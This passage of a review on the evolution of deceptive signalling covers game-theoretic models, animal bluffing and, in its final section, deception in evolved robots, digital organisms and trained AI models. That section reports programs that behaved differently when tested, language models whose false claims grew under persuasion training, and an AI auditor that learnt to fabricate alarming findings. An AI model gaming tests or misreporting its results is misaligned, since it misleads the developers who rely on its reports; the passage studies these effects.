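The full game also includes other strategies, such as never begging and always feeding. Kane and Zollman explain that these die out if the population starts near the cycle, leaving the four strategies above to cycle indefinitely. *Cooperation and Stability through Periodic Impulses* describes the same kind of cycle in a well-known game about mating, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Coy females favour faithful males, faithful males favour fast females, fast females favour philanderers,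 and philanderers favour coy females again.

### What mutation changes

A neutrally stable equilibrium is delicate, because even a small change to the equations could make the population spiral in towards it or out and away. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, report a proof by Huttegger and Zollman that a low rate of mutation makes it spiral inwards. In a population with *m* strategies, they add a term to the replicator equation for each one:

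$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(W_i-\bar W) + \varepsilon\,(1-m x_i).$$

Here *ε* is the mutation rate. The new term is largest when a strategy is rare and becomes negative when it is very common, so mutation damps the swings in the proportion of chicks that lie.

In the begging example with two strategies on each side, the resting point becomes asymptotically stable if one in a thousand individuals switches to the other strategy in each generation. It also moves slightly, to 26 per cent lying and 39 per cent trust. Small swings around it shrink slowly, halving in size about every 260 generations, and the population completes more than a full circuit in that time.

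Huttegger and Zollman also proved that the mixture is asymptotically stable under Maynard Smith's adjusted version of the replicator equation, which divides each strategy's advantage by the population's average fitness:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x\,(W-\bar W)}{\bar W}.$$

Wagner found that the population also settles at the mixture, instead of circling it, when the workers and employers in his model of education and jobs are more calculating. He used best-response dynamics, in which a few individuals at a time switch to whatever would serve them best at that moment. Several plausible changes to the plain equation therefore make the mixture more stable, and the endless cycles are probably the least realistic part of the theory.

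### How often a mixture evolves

Huttegger and Zollman argue that showing a population resists invasion does not establish that it was likely to evolve. An honest equilibrium could be stable but have such a small basin of attraction that few populations ever reach it.

Kane and Zollman estimated these basins by simulation. They generated 1,000 versions of the Sidney game with random payoffs that allowed costly honest signalling, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. After 10,000 generations, honesty had evolved in few runs, and in almost half of the games hardly any starting mixture led to it. Honesty evolved most often when the signal cost only slightly more than the minimum needed to keep healthy chicks honest.

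They then generated another 1,000 games in which sending the signal reduced fitness too little to keep signalling honest, but a hybrid equilibrium existed. They ran these games for 50,000 generations because evolution is slow near that equilibrium. Hybrid signalling was much more likely to evolve in these games than honest signalling had been in the earlier ones.

That comparison involved different games, so Kane and Zollman also modeled games in which chicks could choose between two signals, only one of them costly enough to keep signaling honest. In the vast majority of 1,000 such games, the hybrid equilibrium had the larger basin. Honesty was more likely only when both signals cost very little. At such low costs, parents at the hybrid equilibrium respond to hardly any signals, so the mixture closely resembles a population in which parents never respond. Kane and Zollman suggest that it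 is hard for partial communication to get started when the two are so similar.

Wagner's job market model gave a similar result. He set the cost of the more costly signal at 1.025, just above the minimum of 1 that honesty required, which is close to the best case for honesty. Yet at every cost he tried for the other signal, more starting points led to partial honesty than to complete honesty, and many others led to no communication at all.

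These simulations are good evidence that costly honesty is hard to reach from a random start. They are weaker evidence about how common partial honesty is in nature, because real payoffs aren't drawn at random, and a population that has never used a signal doesn't start with every strategy at a substantial frequency. Kane and Zollman's simulations also left out mutation and chance. The starting point also mattered in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, where simulated populations ended up honest, cheating or silent depending on the payoffs and on whether they began with a random mix of strategies or with eight chosen ones.

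### What chance does to the cycles

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024) instead simulated individual senders and receivers, with random mutations and encounters. Their published data (2024) come from runs of a million generations that began with either honest signals or none. Each individual inherited a tendency to signal or respond, and mutation could change that tendency in small steps.

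Populations moved towards hybrid equilibria where these existed, but they didn't settle there. The levels of lying and trust swung irregularly and often drastically. This fits the weak pull in the begging example, because a population that needs hundreds of generations to settle will usually be randomly disturbed again before it does. The size of the swings depended on how frequent and how large the mutations were. Chisausky and colleagues found that populations that began without signals had difficulty developing them.

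The swings could help biologists identify hybrid equilibria in nature. A population with a fixed rate of mistakes and one with a hybrid equilibrium might look alike in a single year, but a rise in lying should lead to a fall in trust only in the one with the hybrid equilibrium. However, the cycles may take far longer than any field study.

In very small populations, chance can favour complete honesty. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game in which signals are free to send and the sender is in a high state 40 per cent of the time and a low state otherwise. The receiver does best by matching its response to the state, but the sender always does best with the high response. No honest equilibrium exists, because a sender can gain by always claiming to be in the high state. In a simulated small population with strong selection and rare mutations, however, individuals signalled with complete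 honesty 57 per cent of the time. The population was at an equilibrium only 19 per cent of the time.

This happens because each rare mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, and mutants with a larger advantage are more likely to take over. When signals carry no information, payoffs average 0.48 for senders and 0.6 for receivers. Honest signalling raises these to 0.88 and 1. A sender that starts to lie gets 1, a gain of only 0.12. The population therefore moves into honesty more easily than it moves out. The effect fades as the population grows, so it's unlikely to explain honesty in an abundant species.

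### When interests are wholly opposed

Parents have a reason to pay attention to begging because both parent and chick gain when a needy chick is fed. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, studied a game in which sender and receiver share no interest. The sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver then either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if it guesses the result correctly, and otherwise the sender wins.

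Let *x* be the share of senders that lie and *y* the share of receivers that believe. Let *S* be the difference between a sender's payoffs from winning and losing, and *R* the same difference for a receiver. Leaving out a constant that only sets the speed of evolution, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = S\,x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -R\,y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Liars increase when more than half of receivers believe, and believers decrease when more than half of senders lie. Both proportions stop changing when half of senders lie and half of receivers believe. A report is then as likely to be false as true, so it carries no information, unlike begging at the hybrid equilibrium.

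The point is neutrally stable, so a population that starts elsewhere circles it. Reports carry information during the cycle. When 60 per cent of senders lie, for example, a receiver that assumes the opposite of every report is right 60 per cent of the time. Huttegger and colleagues call this kind of pursuit a "Red Queen" chase. They also describe another game with opposed interests, in which the chase never settles into a regular cycle but still transfers information.

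Vieira and Fontanari then simulated finite populations, in which individuals compared themselves with a randomly chosen member of their own role and sometimes copied that member if it had done better. A population of 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers followed the equations closely for about one circuit. After that, it drifted randomly from one orbit to another, with no tendency to return to the original. Eventually it reached an orbit so wide that one strategy disappeared.

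A lost strategy could not return, because individuals could only copy strategies that were still present. Once every sender was honest, for example, receivers that believed signals always did better than those that did not, so belief spread to every receiver. The average time until each side had only one strategy left grew in proportion to population size. Mixtures that populations tend to return to after a disturbance can last much longer, for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

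The side with less at stake usually won. An individual in this model is more likely to copy a successful neighbour when the difference in payoff is larger, so the side with more at stake changes faster. Suppose that senders have ten times as much at stake as receivers, and that 60 per cent of senders lie and 60 per cent of receivers believe. Vieira and Fontanari's formula for the orbits then shows lying swinging between 20 and 80 per cent, and belief between about 40 and 60 per cent. Senders are therefore much more likely to lose one of their strategies first. The receivers still have both of theirs, and adopt whichever beats the senders' remaining strategy.

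With equal stakes, the four possible endings were equally likely, and each side won half the time. In larger populations, even a small difference in stakes decided the winner almost every time. Starting conditions mattered mainly in small populations where one side evolved much faster than the other. If senders evolved quickly and only 10 per cent of receivers were believers, honesty spread rapidly, because a receiver who disbelieves a truthful sender gets the wrong answer. Once all senders were honest, believers took over.

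These victories depend on there being no mutation. If a single liar appeared in a population of truthful senders and believing receivers, it would win every encounter and its strategy would spread, so regular mutation would restart the chase. The result is best taken to show that, without new variation, a mixture that lasts forever in the replicator equation can soon disappear from a finite population.

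### Receivers that learn

An animal that can learn can improve its responses within its own lifetime. *Deception and the Evolution of Plasticity* (2022) compared games in which players had common, opposed or partly shared interests, and found that partly shared interests most favoured individuals that could change their behaviour with experience. These individuals succeeded by learning when to deceive others and when to trust their signals.

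Earlier models showed that when sender and receiver have the same interests, selection typically eliminates the receiver's ability to learn how to respond to signals. This is probably because a learner makes early mistakes that an inherited response would avoid. When interests are wholly opposed, signals may carry too little information for learning to help much. When interests partly overlap, some signals are honest and others deceptive, and the proportion changes over time. Deception can therefore help create conditions in which learning is useful.

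Learning can make the mixture steadier. If parents in the begging example learn from experience and adjust ten times as fast, the same disturbance makes lying swing between 20 and 30 per cent instead of between 12 and 42 per cent, although trust varies as much as before. Chisausky and colleagues similarly found that faster evolution on one side could reduce the swings on the other. The benefit depends on how animals learn. Receivers that can only copy their neighbours may all end up with the same response, as in Vieira and Fontanari's simulations, whereas receivers that sometimes try something new keep both responses available.

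### Where a mixture is likely to last

Mixtures should be most stable when liars harm each other directly. Animals that compete for territory or food often meet rivals of their own type, so bluffers do worse as they become common, even if honest animals are slow to adapt. Where senders meet only receivers, as when chicks beg from parents, stability depends on how quickly the receivers notice that signals have become less reliable. A moderate penalty for lying also helps, as does some shared interest, which gives receivers a reason to keep responding.

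New variation matters most where chance strongly affects which types survive. A small, isolated population could lose its last deceptive signaller or last sceptical receiver, and migrants could then restore the missing type. The risk is lower if each animal sometimes signals honestly and sometimes deceptively, because one animal's death then removes neither behaviour.

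## Bluffing observed within species

The models show that a mixture of honest and false signals can last, but not that any wild population contains one. Finding bluffs within a species isn't enough to establish that it does, because bluffs might also persist when they are too rare to matter to receivers or when checking them is dangerous.

### How to recognise a hybrid equilibrium

In a population at a hybrid equilibrium, senders should vary in how honest they are, and receivers in whether they believe the signal. Lying and honesty should have equal payoffs, as should believing and disbelieving.

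An observer can count false signals and responses in a season or two. It is much harder to check whether honest and false signallers do equally well, because that requires comparing their numbers of offspring. Their success will also seldom be exactly equal in any given year if the population fluctuates around its equilibrium. Adding false signallers experimentally would be a more convincing test. Receivers should become more sceptical, and false signals should then bring less benefit.

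A deceptive-looking type may do better when it is rare for reasons other than deception. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, use damselflies as an example. In many species some females are coloured like males, which may spare them matings that last for hours. If males mistake these females for other males, the disguise should work less well as male-like females become more common relative to real males. Alternatively, males may learn to look for the type of female they meet most often. In that case a female's success depends on how common her type is among females, and the likeness to males is irrelevant.

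Comparing populations can help separate these explanations. If male-like females are disguised as males, selection should favour a better disguise where they are numerous relative to males, because males there have more reason to look closely. *Frequency‐dependent resemblance of male‐colored females to males in a damselfly* reports no such pattern. Male-like females were closer to males in size where they were common relative to other females, which suggests that the mix of female types matters too. An earlier study of another damselfly, the sedge sprite, had found the predicted pattern.

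A rare type can also succeed by exploiting a common type's behaviour. Some male bluegill sunfish look like females and slip into other males' nests to fertilise eggs, according to *The adaptive maintenance of phenotypic polymorphism*, an earlier version of a review by Falk, Webster and Rubenstein. Such males would do better when rare even if they fooled nobody, because each would have more nests to raid.

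### Female hummingbirds that look male

The best candidate for a hybrid equilibrium is the white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird of the American tropics. Males have shiny blue heads and white bellies. Most adult females have green backs and mottled throats, but a minority look like males.

Published figures for this minority range from about 20 to 30 per cent, mainly because some of them include young birds. For *Male-like ornamentation in female hummingbirds results from social harassment* (2021), Falk, Webster and Rubenstein caught 436 jacobins at Gamboa in Panama and sexed 401 of them by DNA. Every male had male plumage, and so did 28.6 per cent of the females, but young jacobins of both sexes look male. A hummingbird's bill has fine grooves that disappear with age, and all 14 females with the most heavily grooved bills looked male, compared with about 20 per cent of the 104 with the smoothest.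 The higher figure therefore covers females of all ages, and the lower one only adults. In Popular Science's *These female hummingbirds don flashy male feathers to avoid unwanted harassment*, Falk gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent for adult females, but the lower end fits the Gamboa data better.

Adult females seem to keep their plumage. When the researchers recaptured birds in later years, three male-like adults and 17 drab females had not changed, but two young females had gone from male-like to drab. The honest and deceptive signallers are therefore distinct types of adult, unlike chicks that beg falsely only on some days.

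Falk and colleagues put pairs of stuffed jacobins on feeders for 26 three-hour trials to find out how plumage affects harassment. They recorded the first response of each visitor that they could distinguish by species, sex or colour. When one of the pair was a drab female, visitors more often attacked her first. When the pair was a male and a male-like female, visitors showed no preference. Other hummingbird species also attacked drab females more often than male-like ones, although the test that excluded jacobin visitors had only 15 responses.

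In total, visitors attacked drab females 510 times, male-like females 529 times and males 751 times. These totals aren't adjusted for how often each type was displayed, and one persistent bird could add many attacks, so first responses are the fairer measure. Still, male plumage didn't prevent all attacks. Some visitors may have discovered that these males were harmless, since stuffed birds can't fight back.

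Among live birds near the feeders, those with male plumage chased others about 1.5 times as often as they were chased. Drab females were chased more than ten times as often as they chased others. These chases show why a hummingbird might hesitate to attack anything that looks male. The researchers couldn't tell which of the male-looking birds were female, so the chases don't show that male-like females are themselves aggressive.

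Male-like females also got more food. The researchers fitted electronic tags to 15 male-like females, 36 drab females and 103 males, and recorded 88,528 visits to 28 feeders over 278 days. Half the feeders held a strong sugar solution and half a weak one. Male-like females visited feeders more often than drab females and fed for longer at each visit. The difference in feeding time was greatest at the high-sugar feeders, where drab females cut their visits short, as one would expect if other birds were driving them off the best food.

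Competition for food is a more likely reason for females' male-like plumage than protection from unwanted courtship. The researchers saw 1,790 attacks on the stuffed birds but only 136 sexual acts towards them, and no courtship between wild birds during the trials. However, in every trial with a drab female, the first sexual behaviour was towards her, and Falk and colleagues didn't rule out that male-like females benefit from avoiding males at other times of year.

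This evidence doesn't establish that the plumage is deceptive, because it would be an honest warning if male-like females were unusually strong. In 2022 Falk and another group of collaborators tested this by comparing the birds' size, use of feeders and burst power, the maximum power their flight muscles can briefly produce. They found little difference in competitive ability between the two types of female. Males were more formidable on average, but the sexes overlapped a good deal. Male plumage is therefore an imperfect guide to strength even in males, and females that have it are usually weaker than it suggests.

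### Whether the hummingbirds are in balance

*Partial honesty in a hummingbird polymorphism provides evidence for a hybrid equilibrium*, published in *Animal Behaviour* in 2025 by Falk, Zollman, Bergstrom and Alejandro Rico-Guevara, presents a model of the jacobins. Zollman explained to Johndrow in *Cloaked in Color* that females benefit from looking male, but if they all looked male, other hummingbirds would stop believing the plumage. The population settles into a state where some females "lie" and are sometimes "believed".

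The model used behavioural data from the earlier studies, which support its first assumption, that females gain by being mistaken for males. The data don't test the second, that male plumage becomes less of a deterrent as more females have it, because nobody changed the proportion of male-like females and watched how other birds reacted. The bluff also works only if opponents can't easily tell male-like females from males. Most male-like females have a wider dark band on the tail than adult males do, but it usually shows only when the tail is fanned, and the birds that visited the stuffed ones showed no sign of using it.

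If the population is in balance, the two types of female must have equal fitness. Since male-like females get more food, their plumage must also have some disadvantage. Otherwise, more females would evolve to keep it, until other birds ignored it or every female looked male. Falk and colleagues found little advantage to being drab. Males strongly preferred drab females as mates, but there is no evidence that female hummingbirds have trouble getting enough matings. Drab plumage might make a female harder for predators to see on her nest, which would be a large advantage, but the feeder studies couldn't measure this.

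A disadvantage at the nest could also keep both types in the population without a hybrid equilibrium. If some females nest where predators are common and others where competition for food is intense, each type might do best in its own surroundings, however common the other type is.

The balance has a consequence for the attackers too. Suppose a bird gains *G* by challenging a female and loses *L* by challenging a male. If there are equal numbers of adult males and females, and a fifth of the females look male, then 20 of every 120 male-looking adults are female. Challenging one of them breaks even when

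$$\frac{20}{120}\,G = \frac{100}{120}\,L,$$

which means that *G* must be five times *L*. Young females make false signals more common. If 28.6 per cent of all females look male, *G* need be only 3.5 times *L*. If a fight with a male is more harmful than this, other birds should avoid everything that looks male, and male-like females are safe for the same reason as hoverflies that live among many wasps. A hybrid equilibrium therefore requires males to be only moderately dangerous compared with the value of the food. Measuring *G* and *L* would be a good test of the model, and probably an easier one than counting every female's offspring.

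For now, a hybrid equilibrium is the most promising explanation for the jacobins. The females differ in honesty, the plumage deters only some attacks, and a type that makes up a fifth of adult females isn't obviously too rare to matter. But the evidence for the equilibrium itself comes from fitting a model to data that researchers had collected for other purposes. The University of Washington describes the work more cautiously, saying that hybrid signals "likely exist in nature".

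The model can also be tested on other hummingbirds. Diamant, Falk and Rubenstein (2021), in *Male-like female morphs in hummingbirds*, examined more than 16,000 museum specimens from 307 species. They had enough females to classify 209 species, and 47 of these had both male-like and ordinary females. The mixture has probably evolved about 28 separate times, which is hard to explain as a passing accident. Diamant and colleagues also found no support for the idea that male-like females are just a by-product of selection on males. Falk told Johndrow that the model predicts when the sexes should look completely different and when they should look the same. If these females look male-like because it disguises them as dominant males, they should be most common in species whose males dominate feeding sites. Diamant and colleagues found only a marginal association with social dominance, but they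 measured whether a species dominates other species, not whether its males dominate its females.

### Mantis shrimps without armour

Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that can strike very hard with their front limbs. *Gonodactylus bredini*, which is about five centimetres long, lives in small cavities on the sea floor and fights to keep them. A resident threatens an intruder by spreading its striking limbs, a display called the meral spread. Like other crustaceans, a mantis shrimp has to shed its hard covering to grow. For a few days afterwards its new covering is too soft for fighting, but it still threatens intruders.

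Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell first described this bluff. Eldridge Adams studied it in Panama, and he and Caldwell reported the results in *Deceptive communication in asymmetric fights of the stomatopod crustacean Gonodactylus bredini* (1990). Adams watched hundreds of confrontations, according to the University of Rochester. Staged contests suit the question because the researchers know which animals have just moulted and the intruders don't.

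Most threats are genuine. *Stomatopod Biology* notes that females guarding eggs threaten more often and defend their cavities more aggressively. In experiments, brooding females were also more willing to keep fighting after an intruder had struck them. An intruder that ignored threats would therefore regularly meet an animal prepared to fight.

The best explanation for this bluff is that testing a threat is dangerous. Suppose that mantis shrimps moult every 60 days and are soft for three, and that soft and hard residents threaten equally often. One threat in 20 is then false. If an intruder wins the cavity whenever the resident is soft and takes a damaging blow whenever it is hard, ignoring every threat benefits the intruder only if the harm from a blow is less than a nineteenth of the cavity's value. These figures are invented, but a blow would have to do very little harm for intruders to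 benefit from ignoring every threat.

In that example, intruders gain a great deal by believing threats, so they are far from the indifference that a hybrid equilibrium requires. Lying cannot become common enough to make them indifferent, because the moulting cycle would keep most residents hard even if every soft animal bluffed at every opportunity. The bluff works partly because it is rare, but that rarity results from how the animals grow, not from selection on lying.

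Adams and the mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons later showed with a game-theoretic model that such bluffing can be stable. They assumed that threatening makes an animal more vulnerable to injury if its opponent attacks anyway. In their stable outcome, the strongest and weakest residents threaten, while those of middling strength don't. Strong animals can take this risk because they can win any fight that follows. The weakest have almost no chance of keeping the cavity by fighting, so they gain the most if the opponent leaves without a fight.

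An animal's strength fully determines whether it threatens, unlike in the invented contest described earlier. Two residents in the same condition would act the same way, so the mixture of true and false threats comes from differences in condition and does not require a balance between liars and honest animals.

### Fiddler crabs with cheap claws

A male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves at females and uses in fights over burrows. If he loses it, he grows another. In most species the replacement matches the original, but in some it is lighter and has no teeth, according to UNSW's *Honesty not always the best policy* (2008). Other males can't tell the two kinds of claw apart by looking. Males compare claws before they fight, so a crab with a lighter replacement can appear stronger than he is.

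*Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (2000), by Patricia Backwell and colleagues, describes the bluff in *Uca annulipes* in East Africa. Up to 44 per cent of the males had regrown claws. This was surprising at the time because many biologists expected dishonest signals within a species to be rare.

Simon Lailvaux, Leeann Reaney and Backwell later studied an Australian species, *Uca mjoebergi*. They measured how hard males could close their claws and how well they resisted being pulled from a burrow, since a crab's success may depend on both. Claw size was a guide to strength in males with original claws but was misleading in those with regrown ones. Only about 7 per cent of males in this population had regrown claws, according to the British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*.

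A male with a regrown claw tends to lose when he has to defend his burrow against a male with a strong original claw. Males tend to challenge rivals with claws of similar size, and a resident can't always avoid a determined intruder. As in the models of aggression, bluffers are penalized when a rival tests them, and a crab looking for a burrow can presumably choose his opponents more carefully than one defending a burrow.

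The British Ecological Society's account attributes the success of the Australian bluffers to their rarity. That is reasonable for a population in which 93 per cent of claws are original, but it can't be the whole explanation for *Uca annulipes*, in which 44 per cent are regrown. Suppose a challenger always beats a crab with a regrown claw and always loses to one with an original. When 7 per cent of claws are regrown, the challenger does better to treat every claw as original and avoid the fight if losing does at least 8 per cent as much harm as winning the burrow does good. When 44 per cent are regrown, that threshold rises to 79 per cent. Either fights in that species are very harmful to the loser, or winning a particular burrow brings little benefit because there are others to try.

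The drawbacks of testing therefore seem to explain the crabs better than rarity does. A hybrid equilibrium fits less well, because a crab doesn't decide whether to be honest. He has a weak claw because he lost a good one, and the proportion of weak claws depends on how often males lose them and how long they then survive. If rivals became more suspicious, crabs would still lose claws at much the same rate. Over many generations selection could favour males that grew better replacements, but that would change how every injured crab behaves instead of dividing injured crabs into honest and dishonest types.

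Females may also help to sustain the light claw. If it attracts them as well as a heavy one does, a male could benefit from growing it even where rivals had learnt to doubt it, as in Rowell and colleagues' model.

### Drongos that change the alarm

The fork-tailed drongo, whose eggs the African cuckoo mimics, also deceives other animals. In the Kalahari it follows foraging animals such as meerkats and pied babblers. When one of them finds a large grub, the drongo may give a false alarm call, and if the animal drops the grub and runs for cover, the drongo takes the food. Most of the victims belong to other species, so this isn't strictly bluffing within a species, but it is relevant here because the receivers hear many signals from the same senders and can learn from them.

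In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) recorded 688 attempts at theft by drongos. They watched 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours, according to DOGOnews' *Crafty African Bird 'Cries Wolf' To Steal Food*. Lincoln Daily News (2014) reports that stolen food made up about a quarter of the drongos' diet and included scorpions and geckos that they would struggle to catch themselves.

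Drongos make their own alarm calls and copy those of other species. Researchers played recordings to pied babblers and timed how long they took to start foraging again. BlueSci (2014) reports that the babblers stayed away from their food for longer when a drongo's call sounded like a babbler's alarm. When the babblers heard three alarms in a row, their response weakened if all three were the same type, but not if the third was different. Wild drongos take advantage of this by changing their call when they repeatedly try to steal from the same species.

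This is negative frequency dependence on a small scale. Each type of false alarm becomes less effective the more often a babbler hears it, much as bees switch to purple orchids after finding white ones empty. But the drongo can switch to another call before its victim learns to distrust alarms in general. Flower and colleagues concluded that drongos can thereby evade the usual limits on frequent deception.

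Changing calls would achieve little if babblers could safely ignore an unfamiliar alarm. Suppose a babbler loses one meal by fleeing from a false alarm, while ignoring a true one does it as much harm, on average, as losing 100 meals, because a hawk sometimes kills it. The babbler should then flee unless fewer than about one alarm in 100 is true. The danger of testing the bluff is again the main reason the deception works, and varying the calls keeps a babbler from learning which ones it can ignore.

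A hybrid equilibrium describes this behaviour poorly. Drongos give both true and false alarms, and babblers vary in how strongly they respond, as we would expect in such an equilibrium. But the babblers' responses change because of what they have just heard, and nothing suggests that they would do equally well by ignoring the drongo altogether. Nor has anyone shown that stealing brings a drongo no more than catching its own food. The two payoffs could easily differ, since a drongo can steal only when another animal has found something worth taking.

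Varying its calls may not work for a drongo forever. Vassar College's *The Need to Deceive* quotes the researchers' caution that victims "may ultimately habituate to all the deceptive signals". A drongo that could keep adding calls might keep deceiving them. The playbacks lasted only three calls, so they can't show what babblers learn about a familiar drongo over months or years.

Flower told National Geographic (2014) that drongos also use false alarms to steal from each other. Nobody knows whether drongos are harder to fool than other species. A drongo that hears an alarm may itself have used the same call to steal food. If that experience makes drongos more sceptical, false alarms should work less well on them than on babblers. Playing the same recordings to both would be a simple test.

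## Deception in evolved robots, digital organisms and trained AI models

Unlike field biologists, researchers who evolve simulated robots or self-copying computer programs know exactly what selection favoured, because they wrote the rule that decides which individuals leave copies. Training an AI language model also favours some behaviours over others, according to a rule that people choose.

### Robots that hid their food

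In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated the evolution of robots that competed for food, modelling them on real machines. Ten robots at a time drove around a square arena three metres across, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also give off blue light, which the other robots could see, without losing points.

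Each robot had 33 genes that determined how it moved and when it lit up. In every generation the researchers took the best-scoring fifth of 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genes, and put the offspring into new groups at random. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

At first the robots lit up at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from there. Robots evolved to approach this light, which was a cue because it had not evolved to inform anyone. But only eight of the ten could feed at once. A robot that lit up beside the food attracted rivals that might push it away, and because the robots were grouped at random, those rivals weren't relatives.

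Mitri and colleagues measured how well the light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply for 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

Yet the robots never completely stopped informing each other, and after 500 generations they were still slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. Lighting up near food is harmful only if other robots respond. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food did less harm. Concealment therefore brings the greatest benefit when it is rare, another case of negative frequency dependence. Unlike at a hybrid equilibrium, though, the two behaviours need not have equal payoffs. Lighting up can persist despite being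 slightly harmful if mutation restores it as fast as weak selection removes it.

The resulting population was varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light instead of approaching it.

The evidence that selection weakened is reasonable but not overwhelming. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 repeats. In another experiment, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up 8 per cent of the time near food instead of 12 per cent. If mutation was maintaining the behaviour, a larger drop might be expected, although selection this weak may need more than 250 generations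 to take full effect. The light remained just as informative, because robots with fewer mutations were better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

National Geographic's headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another* overstates the result. The robots withheld information but did not evolve a false signal that drew rivals to the poison, and blue light still weakly indicated where food was. A robot that stayed dark beside the food might still misinform others, as an animal can by staying silent about food.

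### Digital organisms that failed to replicate when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of experiments that turned out unexpectedly, including a clearer case of deception. Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying computer programs coped with a high mutation rate. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster, and improvements in replication speed would have confused the results.

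He therefore set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

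Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow when the system tested it. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so one that passed could leave unmutated offspring that were not tested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

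The test program was the receiver, and the organisms' failure to replicate gave it a false measure of how fast they could replicate. This is functional deception, and its history is unusually well documented because Ofria knew what the rule deleted and could watch the organisms' behaviour change when he altered the test.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. Many of the other anecdotes describe a badly chosen score without any deception. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once changed a faulty program for sorting numbers into one that always returned an empty list. The tests accepted this because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The output was wrong, but the program behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

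### When training rewards false statements

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader gives high scores to false statements that it can't detect, training will make such statements more common.

That claim is about outputs, and researchers can test it by comparing a model's statements before and after training. Showing that the model represents the truth internally but states something else would take separate evidence, as would showing that it misleads people in pursuit of a goal.

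In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to people. More recent experiments have used simulated judges instead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another language model chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learnt to predict the customers' comments.

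This is close to selection in the biological sense. Suppose that a share *x* of pitches contain a false claim, and that such a pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*. Both pitches are false with probability *x*², and exactly one is false with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). If the trained model reproduced the winning pitches exactly, the share of false ones in the next round, *x*′, would satisfy

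$$x' - x = x(1-x)(2w-1),$$

which has the same form as the replicator equation. If 2 per cent of pitches are false and these win 60 per cent of their contests with honest ones, the share rises to only 2.4 per cent after one round but to 11 per cent after ten. The simulated customers never receive the product, so they have no reason to become more sceptical as false claims spread. The negative frequency dependence that limits many deceptive animals is missing.

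El and Zou used another model to check each message against its source, which was a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The table gives results for the training version that included comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading content, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
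| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the checker detected none in most messages, and some of the increases were small. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading sales pitches would have risen from about 9 to 13. Qwen won barely half of its sales contests, so the extra false claims can't have brought it many customers. These claims may have been a side effect of the training. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how large that side effect is.

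El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales accompanied a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point advantage increased misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but the false claims may not have been the reason.

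An experiment with AI auditors, models that question another model to find out whether it has hidden faults, shows the link between reward and falsehood more clearly. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first scored an auditor on how concerning its findings were. They also rewarded it for its work on models with a hidden behaviour they had planted. Under these schemes, the auditor learnt to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. Such reports would mislead the developers who rely on them.

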